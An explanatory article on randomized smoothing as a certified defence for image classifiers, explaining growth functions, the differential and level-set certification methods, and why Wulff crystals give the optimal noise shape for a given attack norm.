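# Choosing the shape of smoothing noise for a given norm: Wulff crystals and level sets in randomized smoothing

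## What randomized smoothing certifies and what the noise decides

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, provably stable against small changes to its input. The user adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent answer. A theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter that answer. This distance depends on the noise's spread and shape. Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve separately for each pixel, is the usual choice, but for some kinds of change other noises guarantee stability over much larger distances. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) asked which shape is best for a given way of measuring the change. They found that, for a suitable notion of "best", it is the Wulff crystal, a figure from the physics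 of crystals.

### Adversarial changes and three ways to measure them

An attacker can compute a change to an image's pixel values that is too small for a person to notice but makes an otherwise accurate network return a different class. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis et al., 2018) gives the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that leads a self-driving car to read it as a yield sign. Most early defences stopped the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones. To avoid this, certified defences compute a region for each input in which no attack can change the network's answer.

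Defining such a region requires a way to measure the size of a change. An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and a change to it is a vector v. The L1 norm of v is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any value. If the attacker raises the first pixel of a two-pixel image by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.4, the change has size 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L-infinity.

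The unit ball of a norm is the set of all changes of size at most 1. *SoK*, a survey of certified defences by Li, Xie and Li (2020), illustrates that for two pixels the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls are a diamond, a disc and a square. In higher dimensions they become a cross-polytope (an octahedron when d is 3), a round ball and a cube. The difference between them grows with the number of pixels. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 1 may change every value by 1 at once, and in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, that change has an L2 length of about 55. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an L2 budget of 1 allows a change of 255, the full brightness range, in one pixel, or of 8 in each of a thousand pixels.

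### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from the original model, called the base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give on x + δ, where δ is random noise drawn from a distribution q. The probability that f gives the correct class on x + δ is ρ (rho), and g is right at x whenever ρ is above one half. Any change to x smaller than the certified radius r, measured in a stated norm, provably leaves g's answer the same.

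A tiny change to the input may flip the answer of the base classifier f. Averaging over noise removes this problem because the distributions of noisy copies around x and around a nearby point x + v overlap almost completely, so f must give each answer at nearly the same rate under both. The noise is typically far larger than the changes it protects against, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it "drowns out" the small adversarial perturbation.

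To turn the overlap into a number, let U be the set of noise vectors on which f gives a wrong class. Its probability under the noise, q(U), is 1 − ρ. If the attacker moves the input from x to x + v, f goes wrong whenever v + δ lands in U, or in other words whenever δ lands in U − v, the same region moved back by v. The new probability of a wrong answer is q(U − v). Nobody can map U for a large network, so the certificate has to allow for the least favourable region with the right starting probability. Yang and colleagues define the growth function accordingly:

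G(p, v) = the largest value of q(U − v) over all regions U with q(U) = p.

If G(1 − ρ, v) is below one half for every change v that the attacker may make, the total probability of the wrong classes stays below one half, so the correct class keeps its majority and the answer of g cannot change. The certified radius is the largest r for which G(1 − ρ, v) is below one half for every v of norm less than r. This argument treats all the wrong classes as one. Cohen and colleagues' theorem can also use a separate bound on the runner-up class, but Yang and colleagues point out that implementations usually set that bound to 1 − ρ.

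A one-pixel image illustrates the growth function. Let the noise be uniform between −1 and 1, and let ρ be 0.8, so that f is wrong with probability 0.2. A shift of 0.3 moves the noise to the interval from −0.7 to 1.3. The original noise never reached the strip between 1 and 1.3, so the measured ρ does not depend on how f behaves there. The shifted noise lands in this strip with probability 0.15. In the worst case f is wrong on the whole strip, and the probability of error rises to 0.35. A shift of 0.6 would raise it to 0.5, where the guarantee ends.

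For any noise with a density, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst region U. It consists of the points with the highest ratio of shifted to original noise density, with just enough of them included to give U probability p under the original noise. With Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of v, so the worst region is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to v. Cohen and colleagues used this to derive an L2 radius equal to the noise level times the normal quantile of ρ. They also proved that the radius is tight by showing that a base classifier with that flat boundary has the same ρ and fails just outside the radius.

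### Computing a certificate in practice

For a neural network ρ has no formula, and one can only estimate it by sampling. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues introduced, and that Yang and colleagues followed, runs like this for each input:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) to guess the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
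3. Compute from the count a lower confidence bound on the class's true probability, with a 0.1% chance of setting it too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it in place of ρ and convert it into a radius, by a formula or a lookup table for the noise in use. Otherwise abstain.

If 95,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.948, and Gaussian noise with a level of 0.5 certifies an L2 radius of about 0.81. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only about 0.99993, which gives a Gaussian radius of roughly 3.8 times the noise level.

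The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where security must be absolute, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The claim about samples looks overstated for typical inputs. In the example above, cutting the chance of error to one in a million with the same number of samples lowers the bound only from 0.948 to 0.947.

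The amount of computation required is the more serious objection. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 such images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Settings that need less computation are now common. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 passes through the network per input as their reference point, and still call that too much computation for many deployments.

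The certificate uses nothing about the base classifier except ρ, so it works for any architecture, even for a model behind a remote interface. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, lists this black-box character as smoothing's advantage, and the computation and the probabilistic guarantee as its two drawbacks. Relying on ρ alone also makes the certificate conservative, because it has to hold for the worst f with that ρ. The real network is usually not the worst one, so an input without a certificate may still be safe.

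A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, even if the prediction is wrong. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

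### Wider noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

Stretching the noise by a factor of two doubles the certified radius at any given ρ, in every norm, because the noise, region and shift all scale together. Infinitely wide noise still isn't best, because widening the noise also changes ρ by hiding the detail that f needs to tell one class from another. At the extreme, the smoothed classifier gives nearly the same answer everywhere.

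Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet with Gaussian noise show the exchange rate. For each radius they picked the best of the noise levels they had tried:

| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best noise level | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with no attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy at that radius | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

Going from the smallest radius to the largest lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 points. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii. They also found that the best level varies widely from image to image. Their system predicts a level for each input and then smooths with it, which takes about 60% more computation. It adjusts the width of the noise but keeps its shape Gaussian.

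Because of this trade-off, a fair comparison of noise shapes has to hold the spread fixed. Otherwise, a noise that certifies twice the radius may just be twice as wide. Yang and colleagues measure spread by the noise level σ (sigma), the root mean square size of the noise per coordinate, so σ² is the average squared L2 length of δ divided by d. For Gaussian noise, σ is the standard deviation. They trained models over the same range of σ for every noise they tested. Two noises with equal σ can still do different amounts of damage to an image, and only an experiment with a trained network can show how much.

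### The shape of a noise

The density q of a noise distribution gives the relative likelihood of each point. In two dimensions, it is like a landscape whose height at x is q(x). The superlevel set at height t contains all points where the density is at least t. Its boundary is the level set, like a contour line on a map.

Gaussian noise on two pixels has a density with circular contours. Laplace noise, drawn independently for each pixel, has a density that falls off exponentially with the sum of the absolute values, which gives it a sharp peak and diamond-shaped contours. Cube noise, which is independent uniform noise between −λ and λ on each pixel, has constant density on a square and zero density outside it, so its superlevel set is the same square at every positive threshold up to that constant. At σ = 1 the square extends about 1.73 from the centre along each axis, while the Gaussian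 and Laplace densities are positive everywhere.

The contours of these three noises have the same shapes as the three norm balls in two or more dimensions. One might therefore pair each noise with the norm whose ball it resembles, and the first certificates fit that pattern. Lecuyer and colleagues derived theirs from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics from a database without exposing any one record. They treated pixels as records and used Laplace noise against L1 changes and Gaussian noise against L2 changes. Their system was the first certified defence to work on a network of ImageNet scale, though its radii were smaller than they needed to be. A year later Cohen and colleagues corrected this for Gaussian noise and L2, and they suspected that other noises, not yet identified, would suit other norms. Yang and colleagues then asked which shape of level set certifies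 the largest radius for a given norm and a fixed spread.

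## Measuring how fast a noise shape loses confidence under a shift

Yang and colleagues compare shapes by the initial slope of the growth function, which is how much probability the worst region gains per unit of shift when the shift is small. This slope is easiest to work out for uniform noise, where the density is flat and only the shape matters.

### Uniform noise and the shadow formula

Let the noise be uniform on a set S of volume 1, so the probability of any part of S equals its volume. When the attacker moves the input by v, the noise becomes uniform on S + v, which is S moved by v. Part of S + v lies outside S, and as in the one-pixel example, the base classifier can be wrong everywhere in that part without affecting ρ.

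The worst region U therefore contains the whole protruding part, written (S + v) \ S. Its starting probability p lies in the overlap of S and S + v, where every point still counts after the shift. Yang and colleagues obtain

G(p, v) = p + Vol((S + v) \ S),

with a ceiling of 1. The gain does not depend on p.

For a small shift of a convex set, the protruding volume has a simple form. Picture S as a bundle of thin rods parallel to v. Because S is convex, each rod is one unbroken segment. The shift slides every rod forward by the length of v, and that much of it comes out at the front. Added up over all the rods, the protruding volume is the length of v times the total cross-section of the bundle. This cross-section is the shadow that S would cast if light shone along v:

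Vol((S + v) \ S) ≈ ‖v‖₂ × (area of the shadow of S along v).

In d dimensions, the shadow's "area" is its (d − 1)-dimensional volume. A rod shorter than the shift adds only its own length, so the formula gives an upper bound on the gain of a convex set, and certificates based on it are safe.

The same formula appears in pure geometry, in *A Smooth Covariogram and the Transition Between Projection Bodies* (Haddad, Jiménez and Resende, 2026), which studies the volume of overlap between a convex body and its shifted copy. If the body's boundary is smooth enough, the loss of overlap is the length of the shift times the shadow's area, plus an error of the order of the shift squared. The paper writes the area as half the integral of |u·n| over the boundary, where u is the unit vector along the shift and n is the outward normal. The factor of one half appears because a line through the body crosses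 its boundary twice.

A line in the direction of v can leave a non-convex set and enter it again, and each exit adds a piece that protrudes when the set is shifted. The general formula of Yang and colleagues therefore integrates the positive part of v·n over the boundary, and the result can exceed the length of v times the shadow. If S consists of two equal blocks, one directly behind the other along v with a gap between them, the rate is twice that product.

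### Rates for the cube, the ball and the cross-polytope

When a shape in the plane shifts horizontally, its shadow is its height. For shapes of area 1, the height is 1 for a square, about 1.13 for a disc, and about 1.41 for a diamond (a square standing on its corner). These heights are the rates of gain in probability per unit of shift. For a shift of 0.1, the exact gains are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.136.

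The differences grow with the dimension. The shadow of a unit cube along an axis is a unit cube with one dimension fewer, so the cube's rate stays at 1. The cross-polytope's rate is d divided by the d-th root of d!, which tends to e, and the ball's rate tends to √e.

| Dimension d | Cube | Ball | Cross-polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.71 |
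| Limit | 1 | √e ≈ 1.65 | e ≈ 2.72 |

Shapes of equal volume can have different noise levels σ. In high dimensions, the shapes of volume 1 have a σ of about 0.24 for the ball, 0.26 for the cross-polytope and 0.29 for the cube, so part of the gap in their rates comes from the first two having slightly narrower noise. Stretching the ball and the cross-polytope to the cube's σ lowers their limiting rates to about 1.38 and 2.45, but the order of the three shapes stays the same.

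An attacker with an L1 budget may shift in any direction, but for these shapes confidence falls fastest under a shift along a single axis. *On the mth-Order Weighted Projection Body Operator and Related Inequalities* (2023) recalls as well known that the shadow's area is a sublinear, and therefore convex, function of direction. The rate for a weighted average of two shifts is thus at most the same weighted average of their rates. The highest rate over a norm ball therefore occurs at one of its corners, and the corners of the L1 ball are the unit shifts along the axes.

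An attacker with an L2 budget can do better against the square by shifting it along its diagonal, where the shadow has length 1.41. The disc's rate is 1.13 in every direction, so it is better than the square in L2 but worse in L1.

### From shapes to densities: the growth rate Φ(p)

Most noises have a density that varies from point to point. For a region U and a small shift of size r in direction v, the new probability is the integral of q(x − rv) over U. Its rate of change at r = 0 is

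∫ s(x) q(x) dx over U, where s(x) = −v·∇log q(x).

The function s(x) is the relative slope, or the percentage rate at which the density at x rises as the noise moves in direction v. It is positive ahead of the noise's peak and negative behind it. Yang and colleagues define the growth rate as

Φ(p) = the largest value of this integral over all v of norm 1 and all regions U with q(U) = p.

The maximisation over U has a greedy solution. U must have probability p, and each unit of probability at x contributes s(x) to the integral, so the best U takes the points with the highest relative slope first until its probability reaches p. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma for very small shifts, because the ratio of shifted to original density at x is then about 1 + r·s(x). The maximisation over v needs only the corners of the norm ball, since the integral is linear in v. For the L2 ball, every point of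 the surface counts as a corner.

With Gaussian noise and an L2 budget, the relative slope is v·x/σ², so the greedy region has the same flat boundary as the worst region for larger shifts. The growth rate Φ(p) is the standard normal density at the point with probability p to its right, divided by σ. At σ = 1, Φ(p) is 0.399 for p = 0.5, 0.175 for p = 0.1 and 0.027 for p = 0.01, so a small shift can only slightly raise the error rate of a base classifier that is rarely wrong.

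Yang and colleagues also analyze a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖∞/λ), where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate of x, against shifts bounded in L1 norm. Its level sets are cubes. A shift along the first axis changes the density at x only if the first coordinate is the largest in absolute value, which happens with probability 1/d. The density is equally likely to increase or decrease, so the relative slope is 1/λ with probability 1/(2d), −1/λ with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. For p between 1/(2d) and 1/2, the greedy region contains all the points with slope 1/λ, and the rest of its probability comes from points with slope 0, which add nothing to Φ. So Φ(p) = 1/(2dλ) throughout this range.

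The density of uniform noise jumps at the edge of S, so it has no slope there. Yang and colleagues extend the definition to such densities by adding the contribution of the jumps. For uniform noise on a convex S, the jumps contribute all of Φ, which equals the largest value of the product of ‖v‖₂ and the shadow for every p.

### The differential method

The growth rate describes tiny shifts, whereas a certificate has to cover shifts of a definite size. Yang and colleagues' differential method bridges the gap by adding up small steps. It guarantees a certified radius of at least

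R = ∫ 1/Φ(p) dp, from p = 1 − ρ to p = 1/2.

The quantity 1/Φ(p) is the least distance the attacker must cover per unit of added error when the error is p. The integral is the total distance needed to raise the error from 1 − ρ to one half.

To prove this, suppose the attacker moves the input a distance t in a fixed direction v of norm 1, and let P(t) be the resulting probability of a wrong answer. Averaging over the noise makes P smooth, even though the base classifier's answers jump from one class to another.

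1. At the start, P(0) = 1 − ρ.
2. After a distance t, the region of wrong answers, seen from the noise's new position, is U − tv, and it has probability P(t). Since Φ bounds the growth of every region with that probability, P′(t) ≤ Φ(P(t)).
3. Let T(p) be the integral of 1/Φ from 1 − ρ to p. By the chain rule, T(P(t)) changes at the rate P′(t)/Φ(P(t)), which is at most 1. It starts at 0, so T(P(t)) ≤ t.
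4. If t is less than R = T(1/2), then T(P(t)) is less than T(1/2). As T increases with p, P(t) is below one half and the smoothed classifier keeps its answer.

For Gaussian noise, the integral equals σ times the normal quantile of ρ, which is the L2 radius that Cohen and colleagues proved by a different method. The density exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) has a constant growth rate over almost the whole range, which gives an L1 radius of 2dλ(ρ − 1/2) when ρ is at most 1 − 1/(2d). For uniform noise, the rate is constant throughout, and the radius is (ρ − 1/2)/Φ. In the one-pixel example, Φ is 1/2, so the formula gives the same limit of 0.6.

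The method can understate the radius because it allows the worst region to change at every step, while a real base classifier has one fixed region of wrong answers. The bound is exact if the same region is the worst at every step. This is true of Gaussian noise, for which the worst region is a half-space and stays one when it moves. Yang and colleagues prove that the bound is also exact for L1 shifts when the noise has independent coordinates, each with a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave.

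For plane shapes of area 1 at ρ = 0.9, the differential method can guarantee a smaller L1 radius than the exact one. Both calculations give 0.400 for the square. The differential method guarantees 0.354 for the disc, whose exact radius is 0.361, and 0.283 for the diamond, whose exact radius is 0.319. The gap is largest for the diamond because it has many short rods near its top and bottom corners, and a shift of 0.3 has already pushed them out completely.

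### The growth rate at one half and total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region. For an even density (q(−x) = q(x)), this distance is closely tied to Φ(1/2).

The relative slope of an even density changes sign when x does. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so a region with a budget of one half can take all the points with positive slope and no point with negative slope. The integral over this region is

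Φ(1/2) = ½ ∫ |v·∇q(x)| dx, for the worst v of norm 1.

The total variation distance between the noise and a copy shifted by rv is ½ ∫ |q(x − rv) − q(x)| dx. For small r this is r times ½ ∫ |v·∇q(x)| dx. Hence Φ(1/2) is the rate at which this distance initially grows with r when the attacker chooses the worst direction v.

This also connects Φ(1/2) to the shadows. A density is a stack of thin layers. The layer at height t has the shape of the superlevel set at t and behaves like uniform noise under a shift. If the superlevel sets are convex, the rate for direction v is ‖v‖₂ times the size of their shadows, integrated over all heights. For noise on a single pixel with one peak, every shadow is a point that counts as 1, so Φ(1/2) is the height of the peak.

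*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) certifies directly from total variation. No class probability can change by more than the total variation distance between the two noises, so the predicted class cannot change while this distance is below ρ − 1/2. The argument is simple but does not account for how growth depends on p. With Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.6, it gives an L2 radius of 0.251σ, close to the true radius of 0.253σ. At ρ = 0.99, it gives 1.32σ, while the true radius is 2.33σ.

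An even density has its highest growth rate at p = 1/2, where the greedy region includes every point with a positive slope. The radius is therefore at least (ρ − 1/2)/Φ(1/2), and it is close to that value when ρ is just above 1/2. A smaller Φ(1/2) raises this minimum at every ρ, but a noise's ranking against others may change when ρ is high.

### The level set method

Yang and colleagues' second technique computes the growth function itself for a shift of any size. It uses the Neyman–Pearson region for a shift v, which is the set of points x where κ·q(x − v) is at least q(x) for a chosen number κ. Raising κ enlarges the region, and varying it across its full range gives the whole growth function.

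This region's geometry is hard to handle in thousands of dimensions, so the level set method divides the region by contour. On the contour where q equals t, the region contains exactly the points where the shifted density is at least t/κ, which are the points inside the superlevel set at height t/κ after that set has moved by v. When all the contours are spheres, the task is to find what fraction of a sphere lies inside a ball with a different centre. The cumulative beta distribution gives this fraction, leaving only a one-dimensional integral over the sphere's radius.

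For noise with spherical contours and an L2 budget, the procedure builds a table in advance:

1. Choose a grid of radii. For each radius r, search for the κ at which the region's probability under noise shifted by r is exactly one half.
2. Compute the same region's probability under the original noise and store it beside r. This is the largest starting error that a shift of r cannot push above one half.
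3. To certify an input, look up the largest r whose stored probability is at least 1 − ρ.

The table depends on the noise and the dimension but not on the classifier, so it can be reused for every model. With their paper, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) released a code library that includes precomputed tables.

These certificates are exact, but they require symmetry. When the contours are spherical, every shift of a given L2 length is equally bad, so one calculation covers all directions. For a general shape and norm, a calculation along one direction gives only an upper limit on the radius, since another direction may be worse. The intersections of contours are also hard to compute unless the contours are balls or cubes. The differential method covers many more pairs of noise and norm, and often gives a formula that is easy to program and check.

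Before these two methods, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) had proposed a general framework. It replaces the set of shifted noises with a larger set that contains every distribution close to the original by certain measures of difference. Yang and colleagues point out that for noises other than Gaussian, the measures that are practical to compute make this set too large and the resulting radii too small. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still referred readers to Yang and colleagues' techniques for bounds on smoothing schemes without a ready formula.

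### How much the differential method gives away

Yang and colleagues tested the differential method against exact radii for a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖₂√d) and an L2 budget. The factor √d keeps the noise on each coordinate at about the same size in every dimension. For this density the differential method gives

R = ((d − 1)/√d) × arctanh(c),

where c is the value that the first coordinate of a random unit vector exceeds with probability 1 − ρ. They plotted this against the level set radii over the range of ρ. At d = 2 and d = 4 the differential radii were very slightly smaller. At d = 32 and d = 1,024 the two curves were indistinguishable.

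Geometry explains the agreement. The greedy region for this density is a cone with its tip at the centre of the noise. As the noise moves, the worst cone moves with it, so no single region is the worst at every step. But in high dimensions, nearly all of the noise lies in a thin spherical shell far from the tip, where the edge of the cone is almost flat, like the region's edge for Gaussian noise. Moving the tip therefore makes little difference.

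The two methods do not agree for every noise distribution. Yang and colleagues also derive an exact L2 radius for uniform noise on a ball. At σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99 in high dimensions, this radius is about 1.32, while the differential method guarantees about 1.23. The 7% gap does not close as d grows, because some of the ball's rods remain shorter than the shift.

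## Finding the best shape for a norm: the Wulff crystal

Yang and colleagues asked which shape of volume 1 gives uniform noise the smallest growth rate Φ. In every case below, it is the Wulff crystal. For an Lp norm, they suggest, a reader might guess the norm's own unit ball or the unit ball of its dual norm. The norm's own ball is wrong for L1, because that ball, the cross-polytope, has a higher rate than the cube. The dual ball is right for L1, for L2 and, in the plane, for L-infinity, but in three dimensions it is far from optimal for L-infinity.

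### The recipe

Let B be the unit ball of the attacker's norm. The L1 ball in d dimensions has 2d vertices, which are the unit vectors along the axes and their negatives. The L-infinity ball has 2^d, one for each way of choosing a coordinate of 1 or −1 in every place. The recipe has two steps:

1. For any vector w, let h(w) be the average of |w·v| over all vertices v of B.
2. The Wulff crystal Z is the set of points x for which x·w ≤ h(w) for every w.

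The function h measures how exposed a surface is to the attacker's shifts. When a small flat piece of a shape's boundary with unit normal n is shifted by v, it sweeps out a volume of |n·v| per unit of area, and h(n) is the average of this volume over the vertices v. The second step is to place, for each unit vector n, a plane perpendicular to n at distance h(n) from the centre and cut away everything beyond it. The planes with small h(n) are close to the centre and tend to become the faces of the shape.

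In other words, Z is the unit ball of the norm dual to h. The dual norm of x is the largest value of x·w over all w with h(w) ≤ 1. For example, the dual of the L1 norm is the L-infinity norm. If x = (3, −2) and the absolute values of w's coordinates sum to at most 1, then x·w is largest at w = (1, 0), where it equals 3, the largest absolute value among x's coordinates.

When B has finitely many vertices, one can also build Z by adding line segments. The Minkowski sum of two sets consists of every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For example, a horizontal and a vertical segment add up to a rectangle, and adding a slanted segment gives a hexagon. Polytopes built this way are called zonotopes. Z is the Minkowski sum of the segments from −v to v over all vertices v, divided by the number of vertices.

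The two constructions agree because a closed convex set is determined by how far it reaches in each direction. The segment from −v to v reaches |w·v| in direction w, and these values add in a Minkowski sum. The averaged sum therefore reaches h(w), which is the limit set by the planes in the first construction.

### Cube, ball and diamond

For the L1 ball, h(w) is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, divided by d. The dual ball of h is the cube of half-width 1/d, because there is one segment along each axis, and perpendicular segments of equal length add up to a cube. The cube's size does not matter, because the noise can be rescaled afterwards.

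For the L2 ball, the average runs over the whole sphere and depends only on the length of w, so the planes all lie at the same distance from the centre and Z is a round ball.

For L-infinity in the plane, the vertices are (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives, which gives

h(w) = ½|w₁ + w₂| + ½|w₁ − w₂| = the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|.

For example, when w = (3, 1), the two terms are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The dual ball is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The segments here run along the two diagonals of the square B, and their sum is also a diamond.

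The shadow formula confirms that the diamond does better than the two obvious alternatives. The table compares shapes of area 1 under the shift (1, 1), which has L-infinity size 1 and Euclidean length √2. The last row gives the exact L-infinity radius when the base classifier is right with probability ρ = 0.9.

| | Diamond | Disc | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow along (1, 1) | 1 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
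| Rate | 1.41 | 1.60 | 2 |
| Exact radius at ρ = 0.9 | 0.283 | 0.255 | 0.225 |

The diamond is the square turned by 45 degrees, so both have the same noise level σ, but the diamond's certified radius is about 25% larger. This is because two of the diamond's four sides are parallel to the shift (1, 1) and only slide along themselves, while all four sides of the square face partly into the shift or away from it.

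### L-infinity in three dimensions

The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm in every dimension, so in three dimensions the dual-ball guess is an octahedron. The recipe gives a different shape. The eight vertices of the cube B form four opposite pairs, and h(w) is the average of |w₁ ± w₂ ± w₃| over the four combinations of signs. If one coordinate of w is at least as large in absolute value as the other two together, the average equals that coordinate's absolute value. Otherwise it equals half the sum of all three absolute values. Hence

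h(w) = the larger of ‖w‖∞ and ½‖w‖₁.

The first norm alone would give an octahedron with corners at distance 1 along the axes, and the second alone would give a cube with corners (±½, ±½, ±½). Because h is the larger of the two norms, its crystal is the smallest convex body that contains both shapes. The cube's corners stick out of the octahedron because their absolute coordinates sum to 1.5, and the combined body has fourteen corners and twelve rhombic faces. This shape is the rhombic dodecahedron, a common form of garnet crystals.

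At volume 1, the rates under the shift (1, 1, 1) are as follows:

| Shape | Rate |
|---|---|
| Rhombic dodecahedron (Wulff crystal) | 1.89 |
| Ball | 2.09 |
| Octahedron (dual ball) | 2.48 |
| Cube | 3 |

The octahedron's rate is 31% higher than the crystal's and also higher than the ball's. Differences in spread cannot explain this, since the noise levels of the four shapes are within about 4% of one another. Six of the dodecahedron's twelve faces are parallel to (1, 1, 1) and add nothing to the rate, while every face of the octahedron is at an angle to it. Such parallel faces are typical of zonotopes, whose edges run parallel to the segments that built them, so a shift along any vertex of B slides part of the surface along itself.

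The volume of a zonotope is the sum of the volumes of the parallelepipeds spanned by each choice of d segments, which is easy to compute when there are few segments. The dodecahedron has four segments, so there are four ways to choose three of them. Each choice spans a volume of ½, so Z has volume 2. In higher dimensions, Yang and colleagues know of no simpler description of the L-infinity crystal than the zonotope itself.

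### Crystals of least surface energy

The recipe's cutting planes come from the physics of solids. A crystal's surface energy per unit area depends on how the surface is oriented relative to the rows of atoms inside. A small crystal in equilibrium takes the shape with the least total surface energy for its volume. A soap film has the same tension in every direction, so a bubble is a ball. A crystal has flat faces because some orientations have lower surface energy than others.

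According to *Interface free energy or surface tension* (2009), Gibbs (1878) and Curie (1885) studied a special case of this problem, and Wulff gave the geometric solution in 1901. In the modern form stated by Kreutz and Schmidt (2024) in *A note on the Winterbottom shape*, his construction keeps the points x with x·n ≤ φ(n) for every unit vector n, where φ(n) is the energy per unit area of a surface facing n. The recipe for noise differs only in replacing φ, which physicists measure, with h, which the designer computes from the attacker's norm ball.

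The theorem behind the construction applies to any norm h on d-dimensional space. Define the surface energy of a body S as

E(S) = ∫ h(n(x)) dx over the boundary of S,

where n(x) is the outward unit normal at x. If Z is the crystal of h and S has the same volume as Z, then

E(S) ≥ E(Z),

and equality holds only if S is a shifted copy of Z, apart from differences of zero volume. When h is the ordinary length, E(S) is the surface area and the theorem reduces to the classical isoperimetric theorem, by which the ball has the least surface for its volume. For a body of any volume, *Interface free energy or surface tension* gives the bound as

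E(S) ≥ d × Vol(Z)^(1/d) × Vol(S)^((d−1)/d).

Cabré (2015), in *Isoperimetric, Sobolev, and eigenvalue inequalities via the Alexandroff-Bakelman-Pucci method*, recalls that the classical proofs used the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of a Minkowski sum. For a body with a smooth boundary, the argument is short:

1. Coat S with a thin layer by forming the Minkowski sum S + εZ, where ε is a small positive number. At a point where the surface faces n, the layer is about εh(n) thick, because Z reaches h(n) in that direction. The volume of the coat is therefore about εE(S).
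2. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the d-th root of Vol(S + εZ) is at least the d-th root of Vol(S) plus ε times the d-th root of Vol(Z).
3. Raise both sides to the power d and compare the terms proportional to ε. The result is the bound on E(S) above.
4. If S is Z itself, the coated body is just Z enlarged by the factor 1 + ε. The inequality becomes an equality, so the crystal attains the bound.

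Proving the theorem for rough bodies, and proving uniqueness, took much longer. Cabré notes that Wulff stated the theorem without a proof. Dinghas gave a formal argument for convex polyhedra in 1944, and Jean Taylor made it precise in the 1970s. Taylor proved that the Wulff crystal is the unique minimizer among all sets of finite perimeter, a class that allows corners, holes and separate pieces as long as the total boundary area is finite. *A uniqueness proof for the Wulff Theorem* (Fonseca and Müller, 1991, online 2011) gave a more analytic proof of uniqueness than Taylor's, which used geometric measure theory.

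Yang and colleagues cite a version that John Brothers and Frank Morgan published in 1994. Letters from that year, which Morgan made public in *Wulff Shape Isoperimetric* (2021), show that he had thought applying this method to general norms was new, and then found it in a 1986 appendix by Mikhael Gromov. Gromov's argument proved uniqueness only for bodies with smooth boundaries, and Morgan regarded the extension to rough boundaries as the main achievement of the 1994 paper. Taylor had already proved uniqueness for rough boundaries by other means, so the 1994 paper contributed a new method of proof rather than a new result.

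Gromov had attributed the theorem for general norms to Hermann Brunn, whose work predated Wulff's by more than a decade. Morgan obtained Brunn's 1887 dissertation and found nothing in it on general norms. He wrote to Gromov to ask for a reference but received no reply.

### Why the crystal is optimal for uniform noise

Surface energy sums contributions from the whole boundary, weighted by an average over vertices, but the attacker chooses the single worst shift. Yang and colleagues, who first connected Wulff crystals with adversarial robustness, relate the two by comparing the worst vertex with the average vertex.

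Let R(S, v) be the rate at which a shift in direction v gains probability when the noise is uniform on a set S of volume 1. By the general formula for the protruding volume, R(S, v) is the integral of the positive part of n·v over the boundary of S. S need not be convex. The proof has four steps.

1. Like the shadow's area, this integral is a convex function of v, so the attacker's best shift is at a vertex of B. The rate at the worst vertex is at least the average rate over all the vertices, so Φ ≥ the average of R(S, v).

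2. The average rate is half the surface energy. The vertices of B come in opposite pairs, v and −v, and for each piece of boundary only one member of the pair gives a positive n·v. Averaging the positive part over the vertices thus gives ½h(n), and integrating over the boundary gives ½E(S).

3. By the isoperimetric theorem, E(S) is at least the surface energy of the crystal scaled to volume 1. No set of volume 1 can have a lower average rate than the crystal.

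4. For the crystal, the worst rate equals the average rate. Take any two vertices v and w of B, and suppose that some linear map sends v to w and permutes the whole set of vertices. This map only reshuffles the segments whose sum is Z, so it carries Z onto itself. It also carries B onto itself and hence preserves volume. The volume that protrudes when Z moves along v is therefore the same as when Z moves along w.

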